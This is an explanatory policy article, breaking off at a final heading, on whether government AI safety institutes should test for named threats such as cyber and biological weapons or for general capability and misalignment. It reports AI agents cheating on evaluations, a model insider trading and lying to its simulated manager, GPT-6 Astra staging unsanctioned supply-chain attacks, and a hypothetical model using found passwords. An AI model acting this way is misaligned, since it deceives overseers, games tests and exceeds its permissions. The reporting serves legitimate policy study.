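# Should government AI safety institutes test for named threats or for general risk?

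## Government AI safety institutes and what a mandate decides

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises the state on their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. An international network of such bodies now has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. Testers give a new AI model questions and tasks, often before the public can use it, and record what it can do, how well its safeguards hold and how it behaves when it works alone. They cannot look for everything, and what they look for depends on the institute's mandate. The mandate is the text and practice that set what the institute must test, what triggers a test and to whom it reports.

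### How the institutes arose, and what they can do

Araujo, Fort and Guest, in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), trace the British institute to a taskforce on the most advanced AI models that the government announced in April 2023. The Prime Minister announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become a permanent institute. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told Parliament on 2 November that the institute's founding document would appear that day. Its release was timed to coincide with the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain was hosting at Bletchley Park. The American delegation announced its own institute at the summit. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), placed it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal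 measurement and standards agency. Japan launched an institute in February 2024.

Of the two original institutes, the British one is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American one is called CAISI. In 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, the US institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million, while the British one had dozens of researchers and around £100 million. UK AISI now reports £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

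Companies give the institutes access to their models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given the British institute access before release, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA. The American institute's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also describes its agreements as voluntary. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing before release, and that officials from across the government could take part, in classified settings where necessary.

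Most government AI safety institutes cannot block a release. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the institute is not a regulator, will not certify any system as "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI law. Elsewhere, a test result has an effect only if somebody acts on it, such as a developer who repairs a safeguard or an official in another part of government who has powers of their own.

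### The vocabulary of testing

A *threat model* is a specific account of who or what could cause a harm, through what steps, and what AI adds. In one threat model, a fraudster with no technical training wants to empty a pension fund's accounts but cannot write the software to break in, so he gets a chatbot to write it.

*Misuse* is when a person uses an AI system to do harm, as the fraudster does. *Misalignment* is when an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A mild example is an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools) that cheats on a problem instead of solving it. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

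A *capability evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can do. The British institute gave language models 101 microbiology questions and found that their accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, as it reported in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). A *propensity evaluation* is a test of what an AI system tends to do when nobody tells it to misbehave. The same document describes one by Apollo Research, an independent evaluation group, which put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, made clear that insider trading was illegal, and had a simulated colleague pass it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its simulated manager. The institute warned against inferring a real-world rate from this one staged scenario.

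*Uplift* is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. If 10 out of 100 novices finish a task using internet search and 25 out of 100 finish it with a model's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points. This comparison matters because a model can score well on an exam and still add little. In its 2023 work, AISI found that web search and language models often gave users much the same information. The models seemed to help more when they coached people and troubleshot their mistakes.

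### Three poles, not two

A threat-specific mandate names particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. A general mandate is to study what AI systems can do and whether they act as intended, without a fixed list of harms. Those are two separate jobs, and a team can do one well while neglecting the other, so the two kinds of mandate don't fit on a single scale.

Self-replication shows the gap. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, success rates on the institute's tests of whether models could copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. At that date the institute had no evidence of a model attempting it spontaneously. Someone who measured only capability would have seen a twelvefold rise in two years; someone who watched only for misalignment would have had nothing to report. Both would have been right. So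 the choice has three poles (named threats, general capability and misalignment), and UK AISI ran a test close to each of them in 2026:

- **Named threats.** The institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.
- **General capability.** It raised the limit on how much computing power agents may use during a test. The measured capability changed, and so did the apparent speed of AI progress. No attacker figures anywhere in this experiment, although anyone who tests for a named threat needs the result.
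- **Misalignment.** It placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations and watched for supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) that nobody had sanctioned. Astra carried them out more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Two of these tests concern hacking, but the evaluators asked Mythos Preview to attack and did not ask Astra to. The poles are therefore different questions about a system, and a subject such as hacking can come up under any of them.

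A government could add misalignment to its list of named threats. The British institute does something similar. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists "autonomous systems" among six risk domains, alongside cyber misuse and criminal misuse, while its "generalised" research is mostly about better measurement. Whether listing a threat is enough depends on whether anyone can spell out the steps by which the threat would cause harm. For a cyberattack, experts can say what an intruder has to do and in what order. For an AI system with unintended aims, AISI borrows methods from nuclear power and aviation to map how control might fail, and it plans tests for behaviour so rare that ordinary sampling would miss it. That work is harder to specify in advance, so a mandate that requires a finished threat model before testing begins would exclude much of it.

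### Taking a mandate apart

A mandate has at least four parts: the harms in scope, the trigger for a test, the measure of success and the partner agencies. A hypothetical model, Heron, illustrates what each part does. Heron can supply few facts about microbiology but can patiently coach someone through laboratory work. It can find serious software flaws, but only if it runs for days. When it lacks a permission it needs for its work, it sometimes logs in with a password it has found in someone's files.

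**Harms in scope.** Testers with a list of biological and cyber threats will look for the coaching and the software flaws. They have no reason to build a mock office with stray passwords in it, because none of their threat models involves one. Testers concerned with misalignment would build the office and catch Heron's habit of using the passwords, but they might never test how it coaches a novice biologist. A team that studies general capability would notice that Heron can work on a task for days, which is part of what makes the hacking possible, but could report this without asking how a criminal would use it.

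In 2024 the British institute (AISI) could not test every model, so it chose by estimated risk, using training compute and the model's expected accessibility as rough guides. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that focusing on the most powerful systems could miss others that pose a risk. If Heron took little computing power to train, it could go untested. The article also suggests testing at other times, such as when the developer adds a new tool after release or outsiders produce new software for running agents. Heron's hacking might surface only then, months after a clean result.

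The testing process also has triggers. AISI described a tiered pilot scheme that starts with automated tests, with a report in one to two weeks. If something looks worrying, manual work follows, and finally intensive expert testing, sometimes with human participants, which can take several weeks. Heron would do badly on an automated biology quiz, so the study that could have revealed its talent for coaching would never start. AISI lists false negatives in the lower tiers as an open problem.

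One way to measure an institute's success is against a threshold. AISI wants eventually to define in advance which results would indicate a severe risk and should trigger action. Heron, which was stopped after a few hours, falls below any sensible threshold for hacking, so no action would follow. AISI's founding paper set a different aim, to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. By that standard, a sudden jump over last year's models is a finding even if Heron is still well short of an expert. With a threshold, an official knows when to act. Surprise is much harder to audit, because a quiet year could mean either that the institute did its job or that nothing happened.

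**Partner agencies.** UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. CAISI's partners include the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. These partners matter because detailed threat models often need secret information about attackers and their methods. A weapons specialist may recognise that Heron's dull practical advice is what past attackers lacked, where a computer scientist would see help with homework. No government agency has a comparable responsibility for the password habit. UK AISI turned to three independent research groups, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, for its demonstrations of autonomous systems at the 2023 summit. An institute that takes its priorities from partner agencies will probably drift toward dangers that an existing agency already covers.

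An institute's work can also change while its written mandate stays the same. When Geoffrey Irving, now the British institute's chief scientist, was deciding whether to join, most of its technical work consisted of tests for worrying capabilities and for the strength of safeguards. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalls asking what else there was to do, being asked the same question in return, and filling a whiteboard with topics. By October 2024 most of Irving's time went to safety cases for loss of control, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. A reader would not have guessed from the founding paper alone how much weight that work would get.

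### Safety and security

The words "safety" and "security" overlap, and an institute's name is not enough to tell what it tests. In engineering, safety usually means protection from accidents and malfunctions, and security means protection from an adversary. In that usage, Heron's borrowed passwords are a safety problem, and the theft of Heron from its developer's servers is a security problem.

AI policy uses "safety" and "security" more loosely. The Bletchley Declaration counted both deliberate misuse and unintended loss of control among the "safety" risks of advanced AI. "Security" can mean protecting AI systems from theft and tampering, or it can mean national security, which includes protecting the public from fraudsters, hackers and weapon-makers who might use those systems. Misalignment fits awkwardly under either meaning of "security" because any adversary would be the AI system itself.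 Some researchers deal with this by treating the system as a possible insider threat, much as a bank treats its own staff. UK AISI has "security" in its name and still studies whether models would evade human control. But the narrower word gives a minister or a budget office an easy reason to question why an institute is spending money on a risk that involves no human adversary.

### The question

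When the US agreements of May 2026 became public, Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, commented that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. His comment supports testing for a list of named threats. The British aim of minimising surprise supports broader testing, since the worst surprises are likely to be those nobody had modelled. A government with a few dozen or a few hundred testers, and perhaps two weeks with a model before its release, has to decide how to divide them. It can give its institute a list of named threats, ask it to study capability and misalignment in general, or write a mixed mandate, with a general core, specialist teams for named dangers and a procedure for adding new ones. The right choice depends on how often serious harm comes from outside the list and how much of the work on one danger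 also helps against another.

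## What existing mandates tell the institutes to test

The American and British institutes both started with broad instructions, and in 2025 both governments rewrote them to focus on security. The US institute's mission text now lists three dangers and doesn't mention misalignment in American systems. Since June 2026, a separate presidential order has also singled out models for government review based only on their hacking ability. Britain listed a larger number of weapons and crimes. Both institutes work on more than the listed threats, and the British one has continued to study whether AI systems will stay under human control.

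### The US institute under three names

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of an executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The institute's job was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test emerging risks. NIST later described the institute's purpose as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced AI, and listed no particular harms. The institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were similarly general, with research planned "across a range of risk areas".

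In practice, the US institute began to turn toward named threats before the change of president. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested the strength of the model's safeguards. In November 2024, the US institute set up a taskforce with defence, energy and homeland security officials. The taskforce's subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security and cyberattacks.

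President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. That June, according to NIST (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), industry's main contact in the government for testing. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows US science policy, noted that the Commerce Department had adjusted the institute's priorities as well as its name. CAISI was to evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NIST's page for the institute had the same list in November 2026.

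The words "such as" make the three dangers examples, so the institute could take up a fourth without a new text. The word "demonstrable" is more restrictive, because somebody has to show that a risk is real before the institute focuses on it, and few bodies outside the companies have the access to do so. A biosecurity team can run an uplift trial, but no such trial exists for a danger that nobody has thought of. Misalignment was a borderline case in 2025, when much of the evidence came from staged scenarios like Apollo Research's insider-trading experiment. The incidents of 2026 made it much easier to call misalignment demonstrable under the same wording.

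Under its mission text, the institute must also compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems and assess the state of international competition. It must look for security flaws in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and "other covert, malicious behavior". This is the only task on the list that plainly concerns how a system behaves as well as what it can do, and it covers only adversaries' systems. The institute would have a clear instruction to investigate a Chinese model that secretly sabotaged its users' code, but if an American model did the same because its training had gone wrong, the institute would have to treat the case as a cybersecurity problem or fit it under some other task.

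In *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, a White House order of 29 September 2026, Trump told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. The order applies the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence to the new term, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The term therefore doesn't imply that a system is cleverer than people, and "SI" in a recent American document means AI, at least until Congress adopts a new definition. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose one.

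The institute's work goes well beyond weapons and hacking. NIST's news pages list work on the statistics of model evaluations, work on monitoring systems after release, and an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support AI testing at the point of purchase. A draft guide to measuring uplift is open for comment until February 2027, and guidance from October 2026 covers incidents during training and testing. The institute has also studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations. Even a tester who cares only about the three named dangers needs that research, because a model that cheats on a hacking test gets a score that does not reflect its skill. The institute thus came to study a mild form of misalignment through its work on measurement.

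### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns the defence of computer networks. One section sets up a review of new AI models, which works as follows:

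1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the development of a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to qualify for review.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines whether a model is over that threshold. If it is, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
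3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that this section does not authorize a licensing requirement. The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it.

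NIST has only a consulting role here. The mission of its institute, CAISI, names biology and chemistry as well as hacking, but the agencies that set the threshold have been told to measure hacking. If a model could help an amateur produce a pathogen but was poor at hacking, the order would give the NSA's director no grounds to designate it. CAISI could still test the model if its developer agreed, and *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* (Desmarais, 2026) describes the May 2026 agreements as covering biological and chemical risks too.

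How much this matters depends on how closely different abilities go together. The most advanced general models tend to be good at many things, so a threshold for hacking will probably catch most of those that are dangerous in biology. The order also puts no limit on what officials may examine once they have a model. But the threshold could miss specialised systems. A model trained on genetic sequences could be very useful to a weapon-maker and have no hacking ability.

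The order doesn't mention misalignment. Its section on crime directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. If an agent breaks in when nobody told it to, there may be no such person to prosecute, and the order has no separate provision for that case.

The administration did address control in a memorandum that Trump signed three days later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes the memorandum's requirement that AI systems adopted by national security agencies be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". So the government does want the AI systems it uses to do as they are told, but this is not a criterion in the rules that decide which new models get a review before release.

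The same briefing warns that the review could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are "narrowly tailored", or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, meaning alignment with human values, to AI security, meaning protection from threats such as cyberattacks. The warning about narrow criteria is conditional because the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and the threshold is secret. The order does establish, however, that the threshold is for cyber capability, wherever the NSA sets it.

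IAPS, an AI policy think tank, was more hopeful in its reaction to the order. It acknowledged the focus on cybersecurity but argued that the order begins to lay institutional foundations for dealing with later capabilities. This argument has some merit, since secure rooms, access agreements and staff with clearances would be just as useful for a classified biology test. But somebody would still have to amend the order, or write a new one, before a biology result could make a model "covered".

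Earlier rules were triggered instead by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order and 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compared this approach with a classified test of capability. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so it can predict whether the rule will apply. Compute also isn't tied to any one harm, which makes it a natural trigger for a general mandate. But it is a poor guide to danger, because algorithms become more efficient, and a small amount of training at the end of the process can change what a model can do without pushing its total compute over the threshold.

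De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, would use either kind of threshold only as a first screen. Officials would add tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for important changes after training, and incident reports, and would have authority to update the criteria. De Mooy also wants the government to publish which categories of capability can trigger a review. Export controls provide a precedent. The government published the bit lengths at which encryption products came under the rules but kept its assessment methods classified.

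### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August 2026 to work out the voluntary arrangements with developers. A White House official told Axios that they met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Most of what is known comes from people whom officials briefed at meetings.

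Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that, according to those people, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This wording may be broader than the order's. A biological danger is plainly a national security risk, and an official might argue that a model likely to escape its operator's control is one too. Alternatively, officials may use the classified cyber threshold to decide what counts, in which case the broader wording has no effect. The public cannot tell which reading the government uses, and the companies may not know either. In September, a second *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who described the definition as the government telling developers, in effect, "you know what I mean".

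The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, so a developer can't recall them if a danger is discovered later. The institute at NIST partly fills this gap by testing some of them after release. In 2026 it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both open-weight models from Chinese companies. Its assessments of American models are harder to track. De Mooy cites reports that, days after Trump signed the June order, the administration told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments. But the institute's public page includes its assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released two weeks after the order. If the reports are right, the restriction seems not to have applied to at least one Chinese model.

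Other reported details concern procedure. During the review, models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who had used them. Officials from several parts of government would take part, with no single office in charge. The White House encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, so reviewers may see little of what happens during training or while a company uses a new model internally. That timing suits the threat of a member of the public getting hold of a powerful tool better than it suits misalignment, because an AI agent can cause trouble inside a company months before anybody outside can use it. The final copy shown to companies in August also had no process for them to report incidents publicly.

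The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and was withholding every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One record was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the government withheld partly under the exemption for classified information. In August, however, a White House official had told Axios that the administration did not have to broadcast things just because they were "unclassified".

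### How voluntary the American system is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them for nineteen days. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime that is "voluntary" in name only. Companies that have seen the government shut off a competitor's product will be more reluctant to refuse its requests.

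The center is a progressive think tank that often criticizes Trump, and much of its article is about how such power could be abused. But its account of how companies will respond doesn't depend on that charge, and the sequence of events supports the account. The center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Who has the power to stop a release is important to the design of a mandate. CAISSI does not, but its parent department does under export law, and in June it stopped the release of models known for their hacking ability. That gives developers a strong reason to care about the government's view of cyber risk. They have no comparable reason to worry about a poor result on a test of misalignment, which no American rule requires. CAISSI also has no representative among the leaders of Trump's new coordinating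 body, the Super Intelligence Force. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office.

The arrangements could also affect the British institute, which depends on early access to American models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unsettled whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute, which has the larger programme on misalignment, could lose the chance to test some of the most capable models before release.

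Congress could replace these arrangements with a statute. A House bill from June 2026 proposes a Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which was a discussion draft when the Congressional Research Service described it in July, would require independent audits and security testing of the most advanced models. Its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover a large model regardless of its hacking score, which the June order does not do.

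### Britain's change of name

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute and concentrate on serious risks with security implications. The government's examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team, shared with the Home Office, would study criminal misuse.

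The announcement also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This changed its written remit, since the founding paper of 2023 had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the societal harms to be evaluated, alongside privacy and manipulation. An express exclusion restricts staff more than an omission does. A British evaluator who wants to study bias has to argue against a minister's statement, whereas an American evaluator can justify studying a danger missing from CAISI's list by citing the words "such as".

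Loss of control was not among the announcement's examples of harm, but the exclusion did not cover it, and Kyle said the institute's work would not change. The institute has not narrowed its work on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research into how to make AI systems act as intended, with partners that included Canada's institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Its own teams continued to research alignment and ways to oversee a system that might be working against its operators. The 2026 simulations with GPT-6 Astra are part of this work.

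Part of the explanation is probably that British ministers set the themes and left much of the research agenda to the institute's scientists. Irving's account of filling a whiteboard with possible topics is consistent with this. But research that scientists choose themselves is easier to cut than research a minister has publicly promised.

### Japan, Canada and Australia

Other governments have given their institutes less of a security mission. Japan's institute published a *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* in September 2024, with ten headings that include toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security, robustness and data quality. High-risk and unintended uses share one heading, so the weapons that dominate the American list are a small part of the Japanese one. The guide is mainly for companies that develop or provide AI systems, which would run the tests themselves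 at reasonable intervals. A business with a customer-service chatbot can use it, but it offers little help to an official who wants to know whether a particular model could help somebody make a nerve agent.

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with two streams of research. In one, independent scientists propose projects through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. In the other, the National Research Council works on priorities set by the government. Officials can therefore direct research to the questions they already have, and scientists can study ones that officials have not thought to ask. Canada's part in the Alignment Project also brings misalignment within its scope. However, the design does not require anyone to test a given model by a given date.

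Australia announced an institute in November 2025 to monitor and test emerging AI capabilities, risks and harms and to share what it learns across government. This is close to a pure general mandate. It can cover harms that the American and British governments left out, such as discrimination, but it can also cover almost anything else, so a small institute will have to choose its own priorities. By contrast, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a short list of risks that includes loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks.

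The table compares the mandates as they stood in late 2026. The June order has its own row because agencies other than the institute run its review.

| Body | Named harms | Treatment of misalignment | Trigger for a test | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as examples; backdoors in adversaries' systems | Not named; some work on cheating and incidents | Agreement with a developer, or the institute's choice of a public model | Voluntary; cannot block a release |
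| Review under Executive Order 14409 (US) | Cyberattacks | None in the order | Cyber capability above a classified threshold, as determined by the NSA's director | Voluntary on paper; the government has separately used export controls |
| UK AISI | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse; not bias or free speech | Large research programme, though not among the harms named in 2025 | The institute's own estimate of risk | Voluntary; not a regulator |
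| Japan's institute | Ten broad headings, including toxic output, fairness, privacy and security | No heading of its own | Left to developers and providers | Guidance only |
| Canada's institute | No fixed list | Partner in the Alignment Project | None; works by research project | Research and advice |
| Australia's institute | No fixed list | Not singled out | None fixed | Research and advice |

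## The case for organizing around named threats

People who want AI safety institutes to work from a short list of dangers argue mostly from what a small government office can do well. They don't usually deny that AI carries other risks. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, made this argument in early 2025 in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, when the American institute's future was in doubt. Ball thought the Biden administration had stretched "AI safety" to cover algorithmic bias and misinformation as well as catastrophe, and that this made an effective policy impossible and the subject "deeply polarizing". But he thought testing whether a model could cause catastrophic harm in the hands of "determined malicious actors" was obviously a job for government and deserved more money.

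Officials have made related arguments. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that national security had become a cover for "censorship and regulations", and the department told the U.S. institute to focus on demonstrable risks. In Britain, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the prosperity the government hoped to get from AI was impossible "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents". The UK government promised in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the UK institute's focus would be "clearer than ever".

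The case rests on four claims. First, officials can measure a named threat and act on the result. Second, the work needs secret knowledge and specialists that only governments have. Third, a list of named threats gives officials a duty that others can hold them to. Fourth, an institute that sticks to weapons and hacking survives because it stays out of political fights over bias and speech.

### From a threat model to a decision

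The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, sets out most of the procedure for testing against a named threat. The procedure starts with a threat model, which the guide calls a threat profile, covering the attacker's whole chain of tasks. One ability, such as finding software flaws, may need several profiles because a criminal gang and a foreign state would use it differently.

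The tester then looks for the bottleneck, the task most likely to defeat this attacker. Suppose the fraudster who wants to empty a pension fund has a 5% chance of getting software that will break in, a 50% chance of getting past the fund's payment checks once inside, and a 40% chance of moving the money out of reach. If the three chances are independent, he succeeds 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4). A model that raises the first figure to 25% makes him five times as likely to succeed. A model that only improves his money laundering, from 40% to 50%, raises his overall chance from 1% to 1.25%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a tester needs to know which task is hard for the attacker, and why a model's average score across all three would be a poor guide.

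A score also means little without a human baseline. UK AISI gave its chemistry and biology questions to people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience. They averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, and UK AISI reports that the best models have since far surpassed the biologists. Without that baseline, an official might take a model's 45% in biology for a failure. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, virologists answered 22.1% of questions in their own specialties correctly, while the leading model scored 43.8%.

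But most of the attackers in these threat models aren't experts, so the tester also has to measure uplift. The usual method is a randomized trial in which one group has the model and the other has what people would use anyway. NAAIMES (2026), a guide from the international network of institutes, calls this baseline the "status quo" and gives the internet as an example. The American guide would also include existing AI models in the baseline, because it recommends that developers measure marginal risk, meaning what a new model adds to the tools an attacker already has.

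Someone must also set a threshold, the level of help that would change the decision. In early 2025, OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk was the point at which a model could "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", and the company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of it, in a passage that Ball quoted. A ratio leaves less room for argument than the word "meaningfully". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists an Anthropic trial that found uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. No trial can settle whether 2.53 is too much, because that is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

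The last step is the decision. Reflection, an AI company, went through a small version of the process in November 2026 before releasing its model Beam. Participants standing in for novice attackers had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous piece of virology, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need, and used the outcome as one input to its risk assessment. It acknowledged that the study's results were not statistically significant and that nobody had tried the plans in a laboratory. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 makes sense if the question is how much help this release would add. But if each new model only has to be about as helpful as the last one, the help available to an attacker can rise a little with every release without any single trial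 detecting it.

Measuring uplift is the least settled part of the procedure. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found methodological problems at every stage. Some practitioners are now building shared libraries of tasks and keeping fixed versions of their test set-ups so that studies can be compared. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until February 2027, appeared three years after the American institute was founded.

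### A biology trial and a cyber trend

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They received no training in laboratory technique and no guidance on which materials to use. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

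Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, with a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

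The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (making success less likely) to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one. The models it tested are now well over a year old.

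Results on computer-based tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on such tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is apparently an odds ratio, which would explain why it is larger than 17 divided by 5. This study alone would alarm an official, while the laboratory trial alone would probably reassure one. A threat model helps reconcile the two because whoever writes it must decide whether the attacker's bottleneck is knowing what to do or having the manual skill to do it.

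Cyber tests are easier to repeat, since the model, the target and the tools are all software. UK AISI has a set of self-contained hacking tasks and defines each task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. The institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It uses a model's successes and failures to calculate a *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

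In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The newer estimate implies that task length grows nearly sixfold in a year, rather than nearly threefold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which the institute tested that spring, were well ahead of both trends. Leaving out any one model's result keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR found a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, compared models with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

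However, the test is almost too easy to measure the newest models in the study. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and those models solved nearly all of them. To keep results comparable, the institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. It also runs longer simulated attacks on two small company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten, but nobody was defending the networks, and the attacker started inside them. These results are much better evidence of how fast hacking ability is growing than of what a model could do to a well-defended bank.

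### Acting on a result

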